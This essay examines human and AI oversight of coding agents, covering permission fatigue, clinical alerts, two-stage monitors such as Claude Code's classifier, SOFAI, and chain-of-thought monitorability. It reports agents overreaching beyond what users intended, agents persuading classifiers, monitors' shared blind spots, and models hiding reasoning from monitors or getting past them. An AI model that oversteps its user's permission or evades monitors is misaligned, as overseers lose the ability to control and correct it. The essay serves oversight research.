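In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Four in five were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is a reason to expect more care on real projects than in Anthropic's test.

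People may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single technology company. These developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also describes developers who supervise mostly during planning. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for more selective oversight, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

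When they reviewed finished work, the developers in Dhanorkar's study relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, summaries and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues cite this study as early evidence that fast thinking dominates when people work with coding agents, but the interviews don't support that reading well. One developer had a deliberate policy of agreeing on test cases with the agent in advance and then reviewing the test results, because they were easier to check than the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who include one of Mitchell's co-authors, call such shortcuts "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They attribute them to bounded rationality,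 the idea that people with limited time and information settle for a good enough answer.

A deliberate policy can still be a bad one, because an agent can depart from its plan and faulty code can pass every test. But if a developer has chosen to rely on tests after some thought, a prompt to think harder may lead to the same choice, and better tests would help more. The unimodel describes this case more easily than a two-system theory does because, under the unimodel, people can apply the same simple rule either by habit or on purpose.

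### Repeated alerts in clinics

Medical software has interrupted its users for much longer than AI agents have. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of medication and similar alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which can mean either overload, where people receive too much information to pick out what matters, or desensitization, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

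Ancker's team compared the two using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, on topics such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

| Possible influence | Result for reminders |
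|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | Acceptance 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient | Acceptance 10% lower |
| More patients or more visits per year | No detectable effect |
| Time since a new reminder appeared | No consistent decline in six reminders |

The percentages are relative, so a 30% fall from an acceptance rate of 20% would lower it to 14%. They also come from comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that any one clinician became less responsive as reminders increased.

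Limited time, rather than fatigue, may explain the largest effect. If a clinician has time to act on the same number of reminders at every visit, adding one reminder to the median of 3.2 would reduce the share accepted to 3.2/4.2 of its old value, a drop of 24%. That is within the 95% confidence interval of 18% to 40% around the study's estimate of 30%.

Many of the dismissals may also have been correct. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians dismissed 88% of these repeats if they had dismissed the first reminder, and 52% if they had accepted it. A doctor who knows that a patient has refused a vaccine has good reason to dismiss the next reminder quickly. Ancker and colleagues could not separate appropriate dismissals from mistakes in more than a million alerts.

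The study's evidence against desensitization is limited because it could follow only six new reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline, and patients seen later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But an earlier study it cites found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

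Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) read dual-process theory into these results in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, crediting Ancker's team with linking frequent alerts to a progressive shift from analytical to heuristic decision-making. Ancker's team measured clicks, not kinds of thinking, and responses to the new reminders showed little sign of a progressive decline.

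Hospital staff give more practical reasons for ignoring alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician describes opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and not wanting to update the resuscitation status at that moment. A review of patient monitors, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms and sometimes switch them off. People will respond less to an alarm they have learned is usually false, whether or not dual-process theory is correct.

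### Fatigue across a work shift

In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) define decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards choices that take less mental effort. Antibiotic prescribing is the standard example. In 2014, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that the odds of an antibiotic prescription for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. If doctors prescribed antibiotics at 42% of visits in the first hour, that increase in odds would raise the rate to about 48% in the fourth.

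Hospital staff's compliance with hand-cleaning rules also fell, by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, in a 2015 study by Hengchen Dai and colleagues. Because staff already know they should clean their hands, this study, like the laboratory studies of fatigue, is better evidence about how well people keep to a known rule than about how well they notice an unfamiliar error.

Neither pattern proves that fatigue is the cause, because other things change during a shift. Doctors may fall behind schedule, which might lead them to prescribe more late in a session even if they aren't tired. The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* reports more prescribing by doctors who see more patients a day and have shorter consultations, and by those who believe their patients expect antibiotics. In *General practitioners’ perspectives on treatment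 decisions and interprofessional care*, a doctor explains that with several emergencies waiting there is no time to spend 20 minutes persuading someone to go without antibiotics. The patients who come at the end of a session may also differ from those who come at the start.

Researchers also have to assume which choice is easier. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* notes the assumption that prescribing an antibiotic takes less effort than withholding one, so fatigue should lead to more prescriptions. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* predicted fewer test orders late in the day, reasoning that tired doctors avoid extra tasks. The overall trend among its 20 physicians matched that prediction, but only a minority showed significant differences individually. Both assumptions are plausible, but if researchers decide which option is easier after seeing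 the data, they can describe almost any change over the day as fatigue.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, make the related criticism that most of the supporting studies are retrospective and not preregistered. They looked for decision fatigue in detailed records of medical judgments at a national telephone advice service and found no evidence of it. Laboratory work still gives good reason to think that long, demanding tasks make people perform worse. It remains uncertain how much this affects decisions in ordinary jobs, so a workplace that adopts a schedule of breaks needs to test it there.

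### Lost skills and rare errors

Bainbridge's irony of automation is one of two older explanations that predict poor oversight without dividing thinking into two kinds. Operators lose practice, and they also lose track of what the machine is doing, so they have less information when they have to take over.

Developers already describe something similar. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one who wanted a very small change, such as a different font size, and spent quite a while figuring out the agent's code. Another shipped a feature in Go, a language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". In the survey for *Hedwig*, 12 of the 21 respondents worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase. These are self-reports, and nobody measured the developers' skills before and after. But if Bainbridge is right, slowing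 such reviewers down will do little, because they lack the knowledge to recognize a fault.

The other explanation is poor vigilance. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose mind wanders because supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull.

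People are also more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The signal detection model shows how a single process could produce this. Let *g* be the gap in average doubt between dangerous and safe requests, in standard deviations, and *p* the share of requests that are dangerous. A reviewer who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should then refuse anything above the threshold

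*t* = *g*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*g*

where *t* is the distance above the average safe request, in standard deviations. With *g* = 2, the results are as follows.

| Dangerous requests | Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

In every row, the reviewer always pays attention and can tell danger from safety equally well. The catch rate falls sharply because most alarms would be false when danger is rare. If approving a dangerous request is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the best threshold in the last row returns to 1.0 and the reviewer should catch 84% of dangerous requests. A reviewer in a disposable test environment has little reason to be so strict. Real reviewers probably don't calculate this, but they can learn from experience that refusals are rarely necessary.

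Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to check whether reviewers are alert. Planted errors may also help reviewers catch more of the dangerous requests. In the model, raising the share of dangerous requests from 1% to 10% raises the catch rate from 10% to 46%, although reviewers then refuse more safe requests.

Dual-process theory adds little to the explanation of these observations. It could add more if someone showed that reviewers on the job miss more errors when they have less spare attention, and fewer when a prompt makes them deliberate, but the field studies didn't test this. For now the older accounts give more specific advice, such as regular practice without AI and fewer unnecessary alerts.

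### What a three-second approval can mean

A log entry for an approval after three seconds doesn't show whether the reviewer clicked without reading or recognized a routine command. The reviewer may also have read the plan earlier, or known that a backup would make any damage easy to undo.

Even deciding not to read a request can be sound. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a 30-second check catches half of the dangerous ones, each catch takes an average of 2,000 checks, or nearly 17 hours of work. That work is well worth it if the worst outcome is the loss of a company's customer database, but not if it is the loss of a scratch file.

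Planted errors show which approvals were wrong, at least for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, but not why the reviewer missed the errors. To find out why, an organisation would have to randomly vary one condition, such as the number of earlier prompts or the length of a break, and compare how often reviewers miss errors.

### Policies that assume oversight works

In an analysis of 41 policy documents, summarized by Sterz and colleagues, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects that many policies require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. People sometimes accept wrong output and sometimes override correct output, and measures such as training or showing the system's confidence don't help consistently. Worse, a nominal human check can make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people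 can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

Sterz and colleagues find the research more mixed, since people have caught automated systems' errors in some settings. They conclude that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add organisational conditions, including time, resources and clear responsibilities. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

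A permission prompt in a coding agent can fall short on each count.

| Condition | How a permission prompt can fall short |
|---|---|
| Authority | The user can refuse one command, but the agent may try another route to the same result |
| Information | The prompt shows a command but not its consequences |
| Attention | Dozens of safe requests come before a dangerous one |
| Motive | The user wants the task finished |
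| Time | Every check delays the user's own work |

Only the row on attention has much to do with how people think, and it doesn't depend on there being two kinds of thinking. An organisation can address the other four by changing permissions, displays, incentives and schedules. Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight at more than one level, so that other staff look for patterns across many decisions and can have the system redesigned or retrained. Those staff can notice that a reviewer has approved every planted error in a month, which the reviewer cannot see.

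## Tests of AI monitors that pair a fast check with a slow one

The classifier that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts is a two-stage monitor. Its fast and slow checks resemble System 1 and System 2. Engineers can test such a monitor directly, whether or not people have two kinds of thinking. Some designers of fast-and-slow systems still cite dual-process theory, but Anthropic justifies its classifier by cost and accuracy.

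### What the slow check adds

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The fast check flags 90 of the harmful actions and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495, so the slow check runs on 585 actions. If the slow check catches 95% of the 90 harmful actions, the pair stops 85.5 of the original 100 on average.

Even a perfect slow check couldn't raise that number above 90, because it never reviews the other ten. The pair stops fewer harmful actions than the fast check would alone, because the slow check can only clear actions that the fast check has flagged. But the slow check does reduce false alarms. If it correctly clears 95% of the harmless actions it reviews, only about 25 of the 495 false alarms remain.

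The pair also costs less. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a small specialized model, so it is plausible that a slow check costs 50 times as much as a fast one. At that ratio, if a fast check costs one unit, the pair costs 10,000 + 585 × 50 = 39,250 units, about 8% of the 500,000 units it would cost to slow-check everything.

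More generally, if a slow check costs *k* times as much as a fast one and the fast check flags a share *f* of all actions, the pair costs

1/*k* + *f*

times as much as slow-checking everything. Here that is 0.02 + 0.0585 = 0.0785. Most of the cost comes from the slow checks, so a cheaper fast check saves little unless it also flags fewer actions.

The table also includes a pair with a more cautious fast check, which flags 99 of the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones. The table's figures depend on the assumption that the slow check is right 95% of the time on every kind of action, including those the fast check gets wrong.

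| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped (of 100) | Harmless actions stopped (of 9,900) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 90 | 495 | 2% |
| Pair | 85.5 | about 25 | 8% |
| Pair with a more cautious fast check | about 94 | 99 | 23% |
| Slow check on everything | 95 | 495 | 100% |

The cautious pair stops almost as many harmful actions as running the slow check on every action, at less than a quarter of the cost and with a fifth of the false alarms. It raises fewer false alarms because both checks must wrongly flag a harmless action before the monitor stops it. A designer who believed that slow thinking is better than fast might pay for a slow check on every action and annoy users with far more false alarms.

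### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, but many actions never reach it. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review edits later.

Its fast check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then outputs a single yes or no. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the slow check can reuse most of the computation from the fast one. Anthropic says that careful reasoning about every action would cost too much, while the fast check alone would block too many harmless actions. Its explanation does not mention dual-process theory.

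Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in the worked example, adding the slow check made the monitor more convenient and less safe. It would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000. But it also cleared about 11% of the overreach that the fast check had caught, which accounts for most of the 17% that the pair missed. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

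In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without intending to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. The slow check corrected one kind of error and introduced another, which doesn't fit the simple idea that slow thinking corrects fast thinking.

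The classifier still did far better than the paid testers in the later experiment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

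When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive than it would be if it ended the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Shared blind spots

The worked example assumed that the slow check is equally accurate whether or not the fast check is right. Suppose instead that the slow check also misses the ten harmful actions that the fast check misses, perhaps because neither has the information it needs. Slow-checking everything would then stop 85.5 harmful actions, no more than the pair, for about 13 times the price. Testing the slow check only on flagged actions, where it succeeds 95% of the time, wouldn't reveal this problem. If both checks also mistake the same harmless actions for harmful ones, the slow check can't clear those false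 alarms.

Anthropic's two checks are likely to share blind spots because they use the same model and the same material. Neither receives the results of the agent's tool calls. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, neither check can determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hostile instructions often arrive in tool results, and they can't manipulate a classifier that never receives those results. A separate program scans the results for such instructions. It adds more protection than another check of the same material would, because it covers material the classifier doesn't receive.

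People and software can share blind spots too. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier caught (15%). The commands the classifier missed apparently tended to look safe to people as well. If testers could have blocked commands that the classifier missed, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

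Giving a monitor more information can improve it even when having it deliberate longer doesn't. After the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier on simulated attacks, Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more details about the user's project, such as whether the code was public. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Finding out what a fast check misses is expensive. In the worked example, the fast check passes 9,415 actions, only ten of them harmful. Sending a random 1% of these to the slow check would add about 94 slow checks and 12% to the cost of the pair. Only about one such sample in ten would contain a missed harmful action, and engineers might not recognize it. They can measure the miss rate much faster by planting actions they know to be harmful, though this covers only the kinds of harm they think of.

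A fast check's misses resemble De Neys's switching problem, in which nothing prompts a person to question a wrong answer that looks right. But engineers can reduce these misses in ways a person can't, such as lowering the threshold for flagging or sending every deletion to the slow check however safe it looks. The fast check also only has to identify actions that deserve a closer look, which is often easier than identifying harmful ones. A monitor can therefore avoid much of the switching problem even if no one has solved it for people.

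### SOFAI's controller

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) shows how software can decide when to switch between fast and slow methods if it has good information about results. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues say in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* that Kahneman's account of human thinking inspired the design, though they don't aim to copy the brain. They tested it on finding routes across a grid, so it is a problem-solver rather than a safety monitor.

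The program had to reach a goal without knowing where it was or which cells and moves carried penalties. The fast solver chose moves from past experience. The slow solver weighed up the possible moves step by step. A controller chose between them as follows:

1. The fast solver proposes a move and states its confidence.
2. The controller measures its trust in the fast solver as the lower of two numbers: the stated confidence, and the share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no rule.
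3. If trust is high enough for the level of risk, and the route so far is going about as well as usual, the controller accepts the move.
4. Otherwise, it estimates how much better the slow solver would do and how much of the remaining time it would use. It calls the slow solver if the improvement seems worth the time.

Between tasks, the controller also re-solves some old problems using only the slow solver. If the slow solver does better, the controller becomes more likely to use it.

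The results below are for one of five versions of the fast solver, which made a quarter of its moves at random. Each broken rule subtracted 50 points from the score and each move subtracted 4, so scores closer to zero are better. The second test used a faster computer and restricted fewer moves.

| | Fast solver alone | Slow solver alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: time per route | 1.3 ms | 236 ms | 70 ms |
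| First test: average score | −453 | −208 | −122 |
| Second test: time per route | 1.7 ms | 63 ms | 27 ms |
| Second test: average score | −424 | −40 | −104 |

SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in both tests, but it scored better in the first and worse in the second. At the controller's usual settings, SOFAI scored worse than the slow solver with four of the five versions of the fast solver, and with one of those four it was also slightly slower. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues emphasize the first test. The tests show that a good controller can save time, but not that combining a fast solver with a slow one reliably beats using the slow one alone.

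Raising the controller's risk aversion reduced the average number of broken rules per route from 1.75 to 0.94 and increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%. A safety monitor could similarly set a higher trust threshold for allowing high-stakes actions.

SOFAI's controller receives a score for every move, so it can track how often the fast solver has gone wrong. This feedback is the harder part to transfer to AI monitoring, because a monitor that lets a data leak through may never receive it.

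*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version that relies on even better feedback. The fast solver was an ordinary language model, and the slow one was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step. The tasks were to color the points of a network so that no two linked points matched, and to fix a bug in a short program. After each attempt, the controller checked the coloring or ran hidden tests on the program, then told the fast model what was wrong. The controller called the slow model only if the fast model stopped improving or ran out of attempts.

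This system fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the slow model alone. It solved 42% of the largest coloring problems, compared with 2% for the slow model alone. But the fast model got up to 15 attempts with feedback, and the slow model alone did not. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a reliable checker, and a slow model with the same help might have done as well. The tests also used small models from 2025.

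The switch in this system depends on an objective test of the answer, not on anything like an intuition of doubt. Oversight often has no such test. For example, nobody can run hidden tests to find out whether a user wanted an agent to delete a database.

Khandelwal and colleagues also found that showing the slow model the fast model's failed attempts helped it fix programs but made it worse at graph coloring. They suggest that earlier attempts help when an answer needs only a local repair but hinder when it needs rethinking. By analogy, a slow check won't necessarily do better if it sees the fast check's reasons.

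### A governance model that always thinks slowly

The neurocognitive governance model in *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) relies most heavily on psychology. The paper compares an agent's language model to a brain, and the text the model can take in at once to working memory. It cites dual-process theory for the claim that people govern their own behavior through deliberate System 2 reasoning, and argues that agents should do the same.

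Before every action with real consequences, the agent must state what it intends to do, read the rules that apply, and reason in writing about whether the action complies. It then goes ahead, changes its plan or refers the decision to a person. The four layers of rules cover all agents, particular workflows, particular agents and temporary situations such as emergencies. The model avoids the switching problem because it uses slow reasoning for every such action, with no fast check to decide which ones need it.

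Bandara and colleagues tested this on software that manages supplies for supermarkets. They ran each of four scenarios ten times with different wording:

- **Reading sales data.** The agent should go ahead.
- **Placing a $45,000 order.** The agent should ask a person, because the limit is $10,000.
- **Contacting an unapproved supplier.** The agent should choose an approved one.
- **Replacing a supplier during a disruption.** The agent should ask a person.

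The agent made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. If the runs were independent, 38 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 83% to 99%. But the runs were variations on only four situations, so the uncertainty is greater.

Bandara and colleagues emphasize that all 19 of the agent's requests for human review were justified. But review was needed in 20 runs, and in the remaining one the agent failed to refer the $45,000 order to a person. In both of its wrong decisions, the agent found the right rules and recognized the conflict, then reasoned to the wrong conclusion, as people sometimes do.

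Bandara and colleagues conclude that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than as an outside constraint, but their experiment didn't test this because it included no system with outside enforcement. Outside enforcement has an advantage for a fixed spending limit, because a line of ordinary code can compare the order with $10,000 and give the same answer every time. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding such a layer where an organization needs certainty. They also acknowledge that they tested only one workflow, and that hostile text could lead the agent to treat a forbidden action as allowed.

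That last risk is greater because the same agent proposes the action and judges it, whereas Anthropic's classifier judges commands that another model instance has written. Neither design depends on a theory of human thinking, so the agent's 38 right decisions in 40 runs would stand even if Evans and Stanovich were wrong about working memory.

### Token references and useful ideas

AI researchers often take names for parts of their systems from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI* argues that many researchers use the idea as a "token reference" while their methods don't meet psychology's definitions. For example, they treat "fast" as a synonym for neural networks and ignore the idea that fast processes run autonomously. The paper also objects to the claim that people are irrational and AI can fix them, because human biases depend heavily on context.

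Writers use the labels System 1 and System 2 loosely, and in practice a model's label depends on how fast it is relative to the system it is compared with. Khandelwal and colleagues use a language model as System 1, and the Behavioural Insights Team also likens language models to System 1. Roitman calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one piece at a time, and reserves System 1 for small, quick classifiers.

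Anthropic's two checks fit Evans and Stanovich's definition poorly and are closer to the unimodel, since one model reads the same material under two instructions. This resemblance doesn't support the unimodel as a theory of people, just as SOFAI doesn't support dual-process theory, because engineers can build either arrangement regardless of how people think.

The critique is a good reason to distrust a design justified by psychology instead of test results, but it doesn't show that psychology has nothing to offer. The best case for borrowing from psychology is the Behavioural Insights Team's argument about when an AI should deliberate. The team wants AI developers to build a controller that matches the amount of thinking to the task. It acknowledges that the consensus in behavioral science has been moving away from two distinct systems, but denies that this makes it wrong to build two.

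The consultancy gives two examples to show that more thinking isn't always better. In one study, researchers asked language models to predict whether people would see short financial statements as positive, negative or neutral. The models did better when prompted to judge quickly, apparently because the people had judged quickly too. In another, researchers trained models on different blends of intuitive and analytical answers. The more analytical models did better at arithmetic and the more intuitive ones at common-sense questions, and performance changed smoothly as the blend changed. The philosopher Nick Byrd, in *Upon Reflection, Ep. 16*, similarly suggests that good judgment may depend on using slow reasoning selectively.

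The Behavioural Insights Team lists several cues that lead people to think harder, and some have plausible counterparts in a monitor:

| Cue in people | Possible counterpart in a monitor |
|---|---|
| Conflicting intuitions | Two cheap classifiers disagree |
| No answer comes easily to mind | The action resembles nothing in the training data |
| A weak feeling of being right | The fast check reports low confidence |
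| High stakes | The action is hard to undo |

These counterparts are hypotheses for engineers to test. The one based on confidence needs particular care because, as Roitman notes, the confidence language models express in words is often a poor guide to whether they are right. Stakes may be a safer cue, because a monitor can detect a deletion without estimating its own reliability. The Behavioural Insights Team warns that a controller can waste resources if it uses too much computation to decide where to send each request.

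### Written reasoning and human deliberation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The text looks like deliberation, and it seems to give overseers a record of the thinking as it happens, which they could never have with people. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw monitoring this record as a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last.

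More recent evidence supports the warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

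Evans and Stanovich define slow thinking by its need for working memory, and a model's written steps had seemed to play a similar part. If a model can solve a hard problem without writing anything, the analogy with human deliberation breaks down on this point, and a monitor can't take the absence of a written plan as evidence that there is no plan.

The written steps may also leave things out. When AISI told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions. AISI also found that recent models get past some monitors more often than earlier models did.

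Written reasoning can still help a model work something out. Anthropic's slow check reasons in writing before it decides, and the fall in false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% shows that this helps, whether or not the text faithfully describes how the model reached its decision. It is riskier to treat an agent's text as evidence of what the agent is doing. The audit log in Bandara's governance model relies on such text, since it records the agent's own reasons for each decision.

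Anthropic removes all the agent's messages to the user before the classifier sees an action, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve it. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on the cases of overreach. But Anthropic considers it useful to monitor the agent's written reasoning as well. Either an agent's actions or its reasoning may reveal intentions that the other doesn't.
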